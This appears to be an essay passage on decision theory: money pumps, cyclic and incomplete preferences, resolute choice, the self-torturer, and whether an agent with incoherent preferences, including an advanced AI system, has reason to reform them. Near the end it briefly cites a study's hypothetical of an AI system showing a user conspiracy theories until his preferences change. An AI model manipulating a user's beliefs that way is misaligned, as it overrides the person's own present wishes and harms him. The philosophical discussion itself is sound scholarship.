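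Thoma's argument applies only to an agent that has concerns behind its preferences. An agent with only a list of pairwise preferences would have no concerns for them to misrepresent. Even in the diner's case, it is an argument only against the payment. If she forms her preferences by counting concerns, none of the three preferences in her cycle is a mistake.

A mistake among the preferences themselves is easier to find in an example from Grace. An AI system called Assistant-Bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 a week for one that adds morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, can't go to the morning classes, and would have been better off with the original membership.

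Assistant-Bot treated the morning classes as worth at least $2 a week when it bought them and at most $1 when it gave them up. If it values the classes only for what they are worth to its user, and that worth hasn't changed, then at least one of its valuations is wrong by its own standard. Grace similarly says that the system prefers money to nothing, so it has a reason to change a policy of giving money away for nothing. She thinks the natural way to do this is to change the preferences that produce the policy. This leaves open whether Assistant-Bot should raise the lower valuation or lower the higher one.

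### Sure gains

Grace objects that the usual argument includes the loss but leaves out the gains. The philosopher Alan Hájek has made a related point about Dutch books.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will pay £50 for a bet that pays £100 if she is both. He will also sell, for £40, a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist, which leaves him £10 down. If Sarah is both, the two payouts cancel out. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he has to pay another £100. If she isn't an astrophysicist, neither bet pays. He loses at least £10 in every case.

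Hájek noticed that we can reverse such bets. Joachim considers £60 a fair price for the bet that Sarah is both, and £30 a fair price for the bet that she is an astrophysicist. If he sells the first bet and buys the second, he gains at least £30 whatever is true of Sarah. So if the sure loss counts against his opinions, the sure gain seems to count in their favour.

Hájek's solution was to consider every bet that a person regards as fair or better than fair. Anyone can make a sure gain from such bets if the prices are generous enough. For instance, someone who is 50% confident that a coin will land heads could pay £40 for a bet that pays £100 on heads and £40 for a bet that pays £100 on tails, and gain £20 either way. But only someone with incoherent probabilities can make a sure loss from such bets.

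Hájek's original point applies to the apple trader. It considers it fair to buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, and also to buy it for $1 and sell it for $2. The pizza diner has strict preferences, so she won't trade around her cycle in reverse for free, but she might for a fee. Suppose each of her preferences is worth two cents to her. A generous trader could pay her three cents each time to swap her onion slice for pineapple, the pineapple for mushroom, and the mushroom for onion. She would have her onion slice back and be nine cents richer.

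This gain doesn't give her a reason to keep the cycle, because she could make the same gain without it. If she came to prefer onion to mushroom and kept her other two preferences, she would still accept all three payments. Likewise, the apple trader could settle on a price of $1.50 and still be happy to buy at $1 and sell at $2. Reform would protect both from the sure loss and let them keep the sure gain.

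### Grace's question about AI systems

Grace asks whether advanced AI systems will tend to become coherent, and so pursue their goals more consistently. Her essay describes three ways this might happen. A system might have an incentive to reform itself. Its makers might have an incentive to make it more coherent, or the process that selects it might favor coherence. Or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. Only self-reform depends on what the system has reason to do from its own standpoint.

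The people who make or own an AI system may have a reason to change it even if its preferences are coherent. Grace imagines a system that always values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. Its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner has a good reason to correct the system, although its preferences are consistent. Competition may also eliminate incoherent agents, whether or not they have a reason to change. One commenter pointed out that creatures that go round in circles may die out because they waste energy or because other creatures evolve to exploit them.

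The incentive for self-reform may also be too weak to matter in many cases, according to Grace's summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* The incentive applies only to entities whose choices might thwart their own preferences.

Grace's essay criticised Rohin Shah's views. In the comments on the LessWrong version, Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for a system that already cares about something, but denied that logic alone shows every intelligent system must care about things.

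Grace wrote that anything that "weakly has goals" has reason to become a maximiser of expected utility. Richard Ngo didn't think this was false, but he doubted that it was clear enough to assess, because nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to have the preferences that expected utility theory describes.

Grace had tried to explain this by comparing two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only one contains a conflict, and Grace thinks the same can be true of the mechanisms inside a single agent. Ngo replied that her definition of a preference still relies on how the agent tends to act. Thoma's argument has the same difficulty if we apply it to AI systems. To say that a system's choices misrepresent what it cares about, we need a way to identify what it cares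 about without relying on those choices.

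## Avoiding the loss without changing preferences

If the diner minds losing the penny, she has a reason to change something, but not necessarily her preferences. The loss comes from those preferences together with how she acts on them, which is to look ahead at each offer and then compare only what she can still get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. So the remedy may be to keep her preferences and give up this way of choosing.

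### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended one such remedy, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it, even at points where she would have chosen differently without it.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the trader offers to go away for a penny, then offers pineapple, and then mushroom. Suppose the diner plans to refuse all three offers and knows she will keep to the plan. She then compares A with A-minus at the first offer and A with B at the second, and she prefers to refuse both. She goes against a preference only at the third offer, where she would rather have the mushroom.

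Other plans would save the penny too:

| Plan | What she ends up with | Where she goes against a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | A | third offer, since C ≻ A |
| Wait for the mushroom | C | second offer, since B ≻ C |
| Wait for the pineapple | B | first offer, since A-minus ≻ B |
| Pay the penny | A-minus | nowhere |

Every plan that saves the penny requires one choice against her preferences, and the plan that loses it requires none.

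Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. The agent's preference for mushroom over onion should already reflect everything she cares about, so she has no further reason to choose the onion. A defender of resolute choice can answer that the plan serves her ends, since without it she would have paid a penny. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. At the third offer, she prefers the mushroom slice and will keep her penny whichever she chooses.

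This reply assumes that she should judge each choice only by her preferences among the options that remain. But if she minds the loss, she is already using another standard, because she can recognise the loss only by comparing where she ends up with where she began. If that comparison can give her a reason to regret paying, it can also give her a reason to keep to a plan that avoids paying. She gives up little by keeping to it, because all three slices can be equally worth choosing given what she cares about.

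The diner might also care about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited. She may then prefer an onion slice with her plan intact to a mushroom slice with her plan broken, so she can refuse the last offer without going against any preference. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because by the time of the last offer the reasons for the plan have lapsed and the chance of a free onion slice may already be gone. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally want, and not just how their wants fit together. A diner who hates being exploited has no reason of her own to accept this restriction, though a diner who doesn't hate it can't start to just because that would be useful.

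A plan could also protect her if it took away her later options. Gustafsson points out that making a plan doesn't do this alone, since she can still break it. She would need something more, such as a waiter told to turn the trader away, and that might cost her more than a penny.

### Choosing from a cycle

A resolute diner also has to decide which plan to adopt. She can't pick the one with the best outcome, because for each of the four outcomes there is another she prefers. She needs a rule for choosing when her preferences contain a cycle.

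Thomas Schwartz, a political scientist, proposed such a rule in the early 1970s. It allows the agent to choose any member of a group of options if she prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it, and no smaller group within it has the same property. This works well when she prefers every option in a cycle to the options outside it. If a dry cracker is also on the counter, and she prefers every slice to it, the rule excludes the cracker and permits the slices.

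But Thoma points out that the rule doesn't exclude A-minus. The diner ranks A-minus between A and B, so the four options form a larger cycle. If we leave any of them out of the group, she prefers it to something still inside. The only group that qualifies contains all four, so Schwartz's rule permits her to pay the penny.

The Uncovered-Choice Rule is stricter and permits only options that no available option covers. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything she prefers B to. Thoma credits the rule to Nicholas Miller, who introduced it in 1980 for tournaments and majority voting, where cycles are a familiar problem.

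| Option | She prefers it to | She prefers to it | What covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A-minus, B | C | nothing |
| A-minus | B | A, C | A |
| B | C | A, A-minus | nothing |
| C | A, A-minus | B | nothing |

A covers A-minus because she prefers A both to A-minus and to B, the only option she ranks below A-minus. C doesn't cover A-minus, since she prefers A-minus to B but doesn't prefer C to B. The rule therefore excludes A-minus and permits the three slices at no charge, as a diner who minds paying the penny would want.

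The rule doesn't help if she forgets the earlier part of the series. In Gustafsson's example, she plans to end up with pineapple, which the rule permits. The last offer in the standard pump is to trade the pineapple and a penny for the onion slice. By then she can no longer keep the onion for free, so her only options are pineapple and A-minus, the onion less a penny. Nothing covers A-minus any more, so she pays the penny.

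Thoma proposes applying the rule to the whole series. An agent with cyclic preferences must not foreseeably end up with an option that was covered among all those she could have reached. This will sometimes require her to choose against a pairwise preference, as resolute choice does. Thoma thinks this is no worse than the situation of the diner at the counter, who has to take one of three slices and so must also pass over a slice she prefers to the one she takes.

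The comparison between the counter and the trader's offers holds only if we treat the series of offers as one choice among four outcomes. At the counter, she passes over something she prefers whatever she chooses, but at the trader's last offer she can avoid this by taking the mushroom. It is still reasonable for her to treat the series as one choice, because she can recognise her loss only over the whole series.

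### Self-regulation

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, proposed a rule called self-regulation, which requires less commitment. An agent who follows it considers which outcomes she would choose if she could pick directly from all those open to her. She then avoids any step that might lead, through later choices she would be permitted to make, to an outcome she would not have picked, unless every step carries that risk.

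Under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, the diner would never pick A-minus directly, so self-regulation requires her to refuse the first offer. After that, every remaining outcome is one she could have picked directly, and she can follow her preferences as before. She takes the pineapple at the second offer and keeps her penny.

Gustafsson's main objection is that his proof about the Upfront Money Pump still applies. If the diner knows that she will take the pineapple next, refusing the first offer means giving up A-minus for B, which she likes less. Ahmed replies that self-regulating agents still avoid exploitation, even if this objection shows that they are irrational. Gustafsson calls that reply irrelevant to whether rationality requires acyclic preferences, but it matters a great deal to a diner who wants to know whether she must change her preferences to keep her money.

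The method does not protect her against every pump. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her an equal chance of each slice, and the trader offers to go away for a penny. If she refuses, she draws her slice, and he then offers to exchange it, for two pennies, for the one she prefers to it: mushroom for onion, onion for pineapple, or pineapple for mushroom. If she still prefers the other slice at that price in each case, she will accept the exchange whatever she draws. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves her with an equal chance of each slice and two pennies less, while accepting it leaves her with the same chances and only one penny less. She would not have picked either result over keeping the ticket for free. Since she can't avoid both, the exception applies and she pays the penny. A resolute diner could avoid paying by planning to refuse the exchange after the draw, but she would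 then have to turn down a slice she preferred to her own, whichever one she drew.

### The self-torturer

A person with cyclic preferences can seriously harm himself even when no trader exploits him. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described someone who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may raise the setting by one for $10,000, but he can never permanently lower it. He can't confidently tell adjacent settings apart, so he always prefers to take the money and go up one. If he acts on each of these preferences in turn, he reaches setting 1,000 with ten million dollars, in such agony that he would rather be at setting 0 with no money.

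Andreou (2023), in *Self-Defeating Self-Governance*, a chapter of *Choosing Well*, connects such preferences with a strict sense of self-defeat, in which a person defeats values he identifies with although nothing alien to him guides his choices. Andreou thinks that the self-torturer's preferences can be rational, but that he can also go by other things. Another chapter, *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, distinguishes relational appraisals, which compare options, from categorial appraisals, which place an option in a class such as "good" or "terrible". The self-torturer's categorial appraisals may not run in a circle even if his comparisons do. Andreou's principle is that he should not end up in a lower category than he could have reached, so he should stop while his situation is still good, even though he will prefer the next setting.

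This changes only where he stops, not his preferences. It is less useful to the pizza diner, who may well class all four of her outcomes as good. For cases like hers, Andreou has a separate principle that it is irrational to end up with something that differs from another available option in only one respect and is worse in that respect. The principle excludes A-minus, which is the same slice as A with a penny less.

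Thoma agrees that rationality can require the self-torturer to stop, but doubts that he needs categories for this. If his preferences are otherwise sensible, he prefers a setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money to setting 1,000, and also to every setting that he ranks below 1,000. The milder setting then covers setting 1,000, so the Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes setting 1,000 when applied to the whole series. Thoma also thinks that people can misclassify options just as they can form mistaken preferences. The self-torturer's categories only summarise his attitude to the pain and the money, which is what ultimately matters.

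In *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice*, Tenenbaum (2024) questions whether categorial appraisals can play the role Andreou gives them in cases like the self-torturer's. One difficulty is that the categories have vague boundaries. No single increase takes the self-torturer from a setting that is clearly good to one that is clearly not, so there is no week in which he can tell himself that the next step would leave the category. The principle implies that he should not end up at setting 1,000, but it does not identify the step he should have refused.

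Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, defends the standard theory by denying that the self-torturer's preferences are rational. Each extra $10,000 is worth a little less to him than the last. If each increase in current adds the same amount of pain, there must be a setting after which the next payment is worth less than the added pain. Economists reason the same way about the best level of pollution. A rational self-torturer would not prefer to go beyond that setting, so his preferences would not form a cycle, and his categories would just reflect how near he was to the best point.

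But Budolfson also describes a case that makes this reply less convincing. Suppose the self-torturer starts at the setting he knows is best and has a single chance to go up by one. He would gain $10,000, and the difference in pain seems insignificant. It might seem reasonable for him to prefer the higher setting even then. If so, he could accept that there is a best setting and still have cyclic preferences.

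Budolfson's practical objection applies to both Andreou and the standard theory. At setting 0, the self-torturer has never lived with the pain or the money, so he can't know where the good settings are. He also may not recognise the best setting when he reaches it. Budolfson therefore recommends going up until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stopping. He could do this, but because he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, he may be well past the best point before he notices. Going by categories has a similar drawback, because he must learn which settings are good by trying them.

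### Options the agent cannot compare

The case for changing only how one chooses is stronger when the agent has gaps in its preferences rather than a cycle. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, even when one of them costs a penny more, may swap his apple for an orange and then trade the orange and a penny to get the apple back. He has lost a penny, although neither swap went against his preferences.

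His preferences don't force him into this, since he could refuse either swap. Gustafsson argues that he should refuse the first one, because it exposes him to a loss and can't lead to anything he prefers to the apple. But this caution makes him vulnerable to another series. A trader announces four offers and will stop when he accepts one:

1. Keep the apple and pay a penny.
2. Keep the apple and pay two pennies.
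3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay a penny.

At the fourth offer, he might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing risks leaving him with an orange and a penny poorer, and can't get him anything he prefers to a free orange, so he accepts. At the second, he might pay the two pennies or wait for the orange. So at the first offer, refusing risks a loss of two pennies and can't get him anything he prefers to the apple at a penny, so he pays the penny.

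The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends a policy of never taking an option that you like less than one you have already turned down, which prevents this loss. An agent who follows this policy won't pay two pennies for the apple after refusing it for one, or pay a penny for an orange after refusing a free one. He can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that he will end up with an apple or an orange and all his money.

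Thornley also shows that this policy only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so it never requires him to act against a preference. This holds if his strict preferences are transitive, he knows what choices he will face, and he takes them into account. Suppose he passes up an option X to reach a choice between Y and Z. He does this only if at least one of them is no worse than X. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X. Z can't be worse than Y, because then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, and he would not have passed up X.

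The pizza diner doesn't meet the transitivity condition. If she follows the policy in the Upfront Money Pump, she refuses A-minus, then B because she likes it less than A-minus, then C because she likes it less than B. She keeps her onion slice and her penny, but at the last offer she has to turn down a mushroom slice that she prefers to the onion one.

Gustafsson doubts that rationality could require such a policy. At the fourth offer the free orange is gone, and he sees nothing irrational in taking an orange for a penny when one doesn't prefer the apple. Even if Gustafsson is right, a fruit buyer who minds losing money has a reason to follow the policy, because it protects him and doesn't conflict with anything he wants. But he has to be reliable, since if he might drop the policy at the fourth offer, he can't be sure at the first that it will prevent the loss.

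A more serious objection is that following the policy gradually fills the gaps. Suppose he keeps his apple when he could have had an orange and a penny. The policy then forbids him to trade the apple for an orange alone, because he likes that less than what he refused. He must choose as if he preferred the apple to the orange. Each refusal rules out more options, and after enough refusals he may behave much as if he had a complete ranking.

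The resemblance is not perfect. Under the policy, the fruit buyer may swap an apple for an orange, swap it back, and then decline an orange with a penny added, whereas someone indifferent between the fruits would take the extra penny. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests a test based on which outcomes the agent would accept before it starts choosing. If we can improve one of these outcomes without making any of the others unacceptable, there is a gap between them. By this test the fruit buyer starts with a gap between apples and oranges, even if his later choices leave him only one of them.

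How much the gaps fill also depends on how long he remembers his refusals. If he forgets them once a series of offers is over, few restrictions build up, but a trader who gets the apple from him today can sell it back to him next month for a penny more. If he remembers everything he has refused, he is safe from this, but his earlier choices restrict him more each year.

### Whether a new way of choosing is a reform

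The diner's choices change under each of these policies, so we might suspect that she has in fact changed her preferences. One way to check is to offer her a choice between onion and mushroom on an ordinary day, with no earlier or later offers. We can use this test to compare a diner who acts on her cycle with foresight, one who keeps the cycle but plans to refuse all three offers, and one who has come to prefer onion to mushroom.

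| Diner | At the trader's last offer | On an ordinary day | What she loses to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the cycle | would take mushroom | takes mushroom | a penny |
| Keeps the cycle, sticks to a plan | keeps onion | takes mushroom | nothing |
| Has reversed C ≻ A | keeps onion | takes onion | nothing |

The second diner has not reformed her preferences. She still ranks mushroom above onion and chooses mushroom when no plan is at stake. No single ranking of the slices would produce both that choice and the one she makes when a plan is at stake. Someone who thinks a preference is just a pattern of choice could say that her preferences now depend on what she has been offered before. Even then, she would not have the third diner's coherent ranking.

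The distinction between following a policy and reforming one's preferences is less sharp for the fruit buyer. Thornley's policy leaves his preference gaps alone if he applies it to one series of choices at a time. But if he applies it for life, his past refusals affect a growing share of his choices, and the policy comes close to a reform in practice, though he still doesn't think the apple is better than the orange.

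So caring about the loss does not by itself give the diner a reason to change her preferences. By her present preferences, sticking to a plan is also better than changing them, because she turns down a slice she prefers only once, on the rare day when the trader appears. The third diner does so every time she has to choose between onion and mushroom. But the plan has this advantage only if the diner can keep to it and knows that she can. If she expects to give in when the trader offers the mushroom, she will pay him to go away at the first offer.

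## How the possible reforms look to the agent that must choose one

A diner who can't rely on herself to keep to a plan may consider changing her preferences instead, and must then decide which change to make. Grace doubted that there is a well-defined right way to correct incoherent preferences, and suggested that what an agent does may depend only on its design. Grace didn't work through a case, but the pizza cycle is small enough to check in full. Reforming is an action, like accepting a trade, so the diner can work out what each reform would lead to and compare the results by her current preferences.

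Three rankings differ from her cycle in only one pair, and each can be named after the slice it puts first. The onion repair is A ≻ B ≻ C, the pineapple repair is B ≻ C ≻ A, and the mushroom repair is C ≻ A ≻ B.

Suppose that reforming her preferences has no downside in itself, and that she cares only about which slice she eats and what she pays for it. The value of a reform then depends on the choices she will face.

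### Separate choices between two slices

Suppose first that she only ever chooses between two slices, and that no choice affects a later one.

| On offer | Stays as she is | Onion repair | Pineapple repair | Mushroom repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion or pineapple | A | A | B | A |
| Pineapple or mushroom | B | B | B | C |
| Onion or mushroom | C | A | C | C |

Each repair gives her the same slice as staying does in two of the rows, and a slice she now likes less in the third. Staying therefore weakly dominates each repair, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. No other strict ranking would do better, because every one departs from her cycle in at least one row.

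This has little to do with the cycle. If a person with coherent preferences already takes what she prefers every time, changing her preferences can't improve her choices as judged by the preferences she started with.

If someone forced the diner to pick a repair, she could still rank the three. Suppose that in a typical year she chooses 60 times between onion and pineapple, 30 times between pineapple and mushroom, and 10 times between onion and mushroom, and that all three preferences are equally strong. The onion repair would then give her the wrong slice, as she now sees it, 10 times a year, the mushroom repair 30 times, and the pineapple repair 60 times. So she ranks the onion repair first, the mushroom repair second and the pineapple repair third, but she would rather keep her current preferences than adopt any of them.

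### The repairs in the Upfront Money Pump

Now suppose she is about to meet the trader from the Upfront Money Pump and can change her preferences before he starts. For each repair, she must also decide where to rank A-minus, the onion slice less a penny.

| Reform | Her ranking | What she does | Result | Compared with staying, by her present preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the cycle | pays the penny | A-minus | |
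| Onion repair | A ≻ A-minus ≻ B ≻ C | refuses every offer | A | better |
| Pineapple repair | B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A-minus | takes the pineapple | B | worse |
| Mushroom repair | C ≻ A ≻ A-minus ≻ B | waits for the mushroom | C | better |

The agent prefers two of the repairs to keeping her current preferences, but she ranks the pineapple repair below keeping them. If she keeps them, she pays the trader a penny and ends up with A-minus. The pineapple repair would save her the penny, but she would end up with the trader's pineapple, and she now prefers A-minus to pineapple.

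This time she can't rank the repairs. Each repair gets her the slice it is named after, so she ranks the repairs as she ranks the slices. She prefers the onion repair to the pineapple repair, the pineapple repair to the mushroom repair, and the mushroom repair to the onion repair, which is the same cycle that the repairs are meant to remove.

So she has a reason to reform her preferences but no reason to prefer any one repair. Under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, she may not stay as she is, because the onion repair covers staying. But the rule permits all three repairs, including the pineapple one, which she likes less than staying. Making the result of staying worse wouldn't help her choose. Even if she preferred any of the slices to that result, she would prefer all three repairs to staying, but her preferences among the repairs would still form a cycle.

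The new cycle can be exploited too. Suppose a hypnotist can install any of the repairs and charges a penny to change a booking. A diner who takes each offer as it comes would pay to switch from the onion repair to the mushroom, then to the pineapple, then back to the onion. The switching ends once the hypnotist has installed a repair, since a diner with the onion repair, for example, no longer wants another.

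She also cannot choose between the repairs by asking how she would feel afterwards, because she would approve of whichever one she adopted. After the onion repair, she would end up with onion and rank it first, and the same would be true of pineapple after the pineapple repair.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Under one theory of preference, the diner could have cyclic preferences and still have something to choose. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn argued that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. In one of his examples, there are four bets on an event with four equally likely results. The first bet pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 or $7,000, depending on the result. Each later bet moves the prizes along by one place, so the second pays $9,000, $8,000, $7,000 or $10,000. The first bet pays $1,000 more than the second in three results out of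 four and $3,000 less in the other. The second compares in the same way with the third, the third with the fourth, and the fourth with the first. Someone who prefers whichever of two bets will probably pay more therefore has cyclic preferences, although all four bets offer the same prizes with the same chances.

In the standard theory, each option has a utility, and u(X) − u(Y) measures how strongly the agent prefers X to Y. Fishburn's theory drops the separate utilities and starts from a number φ(X, Y) for each pair, which is positive if the agent prefers X and negative if she prefers Y. It makes two assumptions about these numbers:

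- Skew symmetry: φ(X, Y) = −φ(Y, X). If she prefers onion to pineapple by 2, then she prefers pineapple to onion by −2.
- Bilinearity: to compare two lotteries p and q, we take every pair of outcomes they could produce and average the strengths, weighted by the chances. In symbols, φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y), where the sum runs over all outcomes x of p and y of q.

The agent prefers p to q if φ(p, q) is above zero. Only the scale of the numbers is arbitrary, so we can multiply them all by the same positive number without changing the agent's preferences. The standard theory is the special case in which φ(X, Y) is always the difference between the utilities of X and Y, so cycles can't occur.

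*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) explains that preferences of this kind need not satisfy transitivity or independence, but that John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem still guarantees that some lottery is at least as good as every other. If two players each name an option and φ gives the first player's winnings, neither has an advantage, so each has some way of mixing the options at random that never loses on average. In rock, paper, scissors, a player can do this by showing each hand a third of the time. The corresponding lottery for an agent with cyclic preferences is a maximal lottery.

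The diner could draw one of the three repairs, each with a one-third chance. If all her preferences have a strength of 1, the draw compares with the alternatives as follows:

| The draw against | If it gives onion | If it gives pineapple | If it gives mushroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion repair | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pineapple repair | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mushroom repair | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
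| Staying (A-minus) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The draw ties with each repair and beats staying by 1/3. This calculation assumes that all her preferences are equally strong, so a penny matters as much as the difference between two slices, but the result doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose each preference between slices is worth two cents to her. She then prefers onion to A-minus by one cent, mushroom to A-minus by three cents, and A-minus to pineapple by one cent, so the draw beats staying by an average of one cent.

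Brandl and Brandt (2017), *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, includes an example in which the strengths differ. A hundred delegates vote on four budget proposals. The first beats the second by 40 votes, the second beats the third by 10, and the third beats the first by 10. The fourth, like A-minus, loses to the first and third but beats the second. The best mixture gives the third proposal a weight of two thirds, the first and second one sixth each, and the fourth nothing. By the same calculation, if the diner's preference for onion over pineapple were four times as strong as her other two preferences between slices, she should give the mushroom repair a two-thirds chance. The strong preference makes onion harder to reject, and she prefers mushroom to onion, so mushroom gets the most weight even though her strongest preference is between the other two slices.

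A maximal lottery has the advantage that she prefers nothing else to it, whereas she prefers the mushroom repair to the onion repair. But it doesn't give her a reason to draw rather than adopt the onion repair, because the lottery and the onion repair tie.

### After the draw

Brandl and Brandt suggest that an agent who can choose such a mixture avoids the money pump, because he would never be tempted to exchange his favourite one. This is right for a budget, since the best mixture of the proposals is itself a way of dividing the money (about 25% for education, 27% for transport, 30% for health and 18% for the military) and remains a mixture after the vote. The diner's draw, however, leaves him with a single repair instead of a mixture, so he could still be tempted to exchange it.

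Suppose the draw picks the pineapple repair. The agent hasn't changed yet, so she still prefers A-minus to pineapple and would rather stay as she is and pay the trader. If she is free to do that, she will, and she can foresee this. So before the draw she faces a one-third chance each of the onion repair, the mushroom repair and staying as she is. If her preferences are equally strong, this beats staying for certain by 2/3, but loses to a binding draw by 1/9 and to the mushroom repair by 2/3. Being able to back out makes the draw worse by her own preferences, even though she would prefer to back out whenever it picked the pineapple repair.

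If she can switch to another repair after the draw, she will want to, whatever the result. She would exchange the onion repair for the mushroom one, the pineapple for the onion, and the mushroom for the pineapple. Each repair would still have a one-third chance, so any fee she paid to switch would be wasted.

LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, found the same problem in a more general setting. They compared choosing an option in one step with two ways of choosing in stages, where the agent first picks a group of options and then chooses from within it. The three procedures can give radically different results when preferences are cyclic, but they always give the same result when preferences are transitive, even if the agent violates independence. LaValle and Fishburn thought that cyclic preferences belong in the theory of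 rational choice, but they accepted that this result can count as an argument for transitivity.

The diner would have a bigger difficulty if she were drawing a slice instead of a repair, because she would still have her cycle and want a different slice. Once the pineapple repair is installed, she ranks pineapple first and no longer wants to swap. She is tempted only between the draw and the repair, so she could avoid the temptation by asking the hypnotist to do both before telling her the result.

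She could also become indifferent between the three slices. Grace expects an agent that is indifferent between a red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue balls to settle on a rate in between, such as twelve. The pizza cycle has no such midpoint, and indifference is the nearest thing to one. An indifferent diner would still refuse to pay the penny. If she then picked a slice at random, with equal odds for each, she would face the same lottery as before and would not want to exchange the slice she got. On ordinary days, though, this reform would serve her current preferences less well than reversing one of them. If she chose at random, she would take the slice she now likes less half the time in all three kinds of choice, whereas reversing one preference would make her take it every time, but in only one kind of choice.

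### Preferences that change with time

Other incoherent agents find it easier to rank reforms. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) describes a person whose preferences over plans are transitive at every moment but change over time. The weight she gives to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is. Unless that weight falls at a constant rate, she will tend to abandon her plans, even if nothing unexpected happens.

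Suppose a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. She might give an apple today a weight of 1, an apple tomorrow 0.4, an apple in 50 days 0.10, and an apple in 51 days 0.09. Today, she values two apples on day 51 at 0.18 and one apple on day 50 at 0.10, so she prefers the two. When day 50 comes, she will value the single apple at 1 and the two apples at 0.8, so she will take the single apple.

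Strotz noted that such a person can bind herself in advance, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty. He himself took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. The apple eater can compare her options by a single number:

- Bind herself for free: 0.18.
- Bind herself at a cost of 0.05 of an apple today: 0.13.
- Leave the choice open: 0.10.

These options can't form a cycle. She would give up as much as 0.08 of an apple today to make sure that she waits. A penalty of more than 0.2 of an apple for not waiting on day 50 would also make her wait, so she would never incur it. She would welcome a change in her later preferences that made her patient on day 50, because that too would make her wait.

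Her later self would disagree, and Strotz did not think that the earlier self should always win. He asked at which date a person who sets up an irrevocable trust is sovereign over it, and compared someone's successive selves to an infinity of different people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar disagreement. An AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now wants the system never to show them, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. Once we decide which Bob to listen to, we can work out what to do from his preferences. The diner, however, has only one present standpoint, and it doesn't settle which repair is best.

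The draw, however, gives her Strotz's problem as well as her own. Shefrin (2025) counts two kinds of behaviour as dynamic inconsistency: putting things off, and abandoning plans about future risks as events unfold. A diner who backs out when the draw gives her the pineapple repair is abandoning such a plan. She can also use Strotz's remedy, because before the draw she prefers a binding draw to one she can escape, by the 1/9 calculated above.

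### When a repair is worth having

In practice the diner would probably face both ordinary choices and series of offers. Suppose again that each preference between slices is worth two cents to her, and that gains and losses on separate days add up. For every meeting with the trader, she makes a certain number of ordinary choices of each kind. The table gives the value of each repair, in cents, compared with staying as she is.

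| Ordinary choices of each kind per meeting | Onion repair | Pineapple repair | Mushroom repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 | −1 |

With two or more ordinary choices of each kind per meeting, staying is best. With none, she has the cycle among the repairs. With one of each, only the mushroom repair beats staying, but she prefers the pineapple repair to the mushroom repair by two cents, and staying to the pineapple repair by three. Staying is now part of a cycle, so she no longer has a clear reason to repair her preferences at all.

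Hardly anyone meets such a trader, so most diners are well below the last row of the table and do best by their present preferences if they don't reform them. This could change if they often faced series of choices like the trader's, as the self-torturer does every week with the device.

The diner doesn't need to repair her preferences if she can keep to a plan. Otherwise, a repair may be worthwhile, provided she can foresee the offers and change her preferences before they begin. To choose between the repairs without relying on chance, she would need to consider something beyond these pairwise preferences, such as the concerns behind them.

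## Whether incoherence itself gives a reason to change

A diner with cyclic preferences who never meets a trader loses nothing through the cycle, and she does best by her pairwise preferences if she keeps it. She could still object to the cycle itself, as Savage did when someone pointed out a cycle in his own preferences. But Savage had already adopted transitivity as a principle, and the diner may never have thought about it.

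### Standards that every agent holds

In a 1985 essay included in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) asked how we can call someone irrational without merely disagreeing with their values. He answered that the person must have departed from their own standards. No belief is irrational on its own. Someone who believes his lottery ticket will win may have inside information, and he is irrational only if he also believes he has one chance in many. The same is true of preferences, since nobody would object to any one of the diner's three preferences, taken alone.

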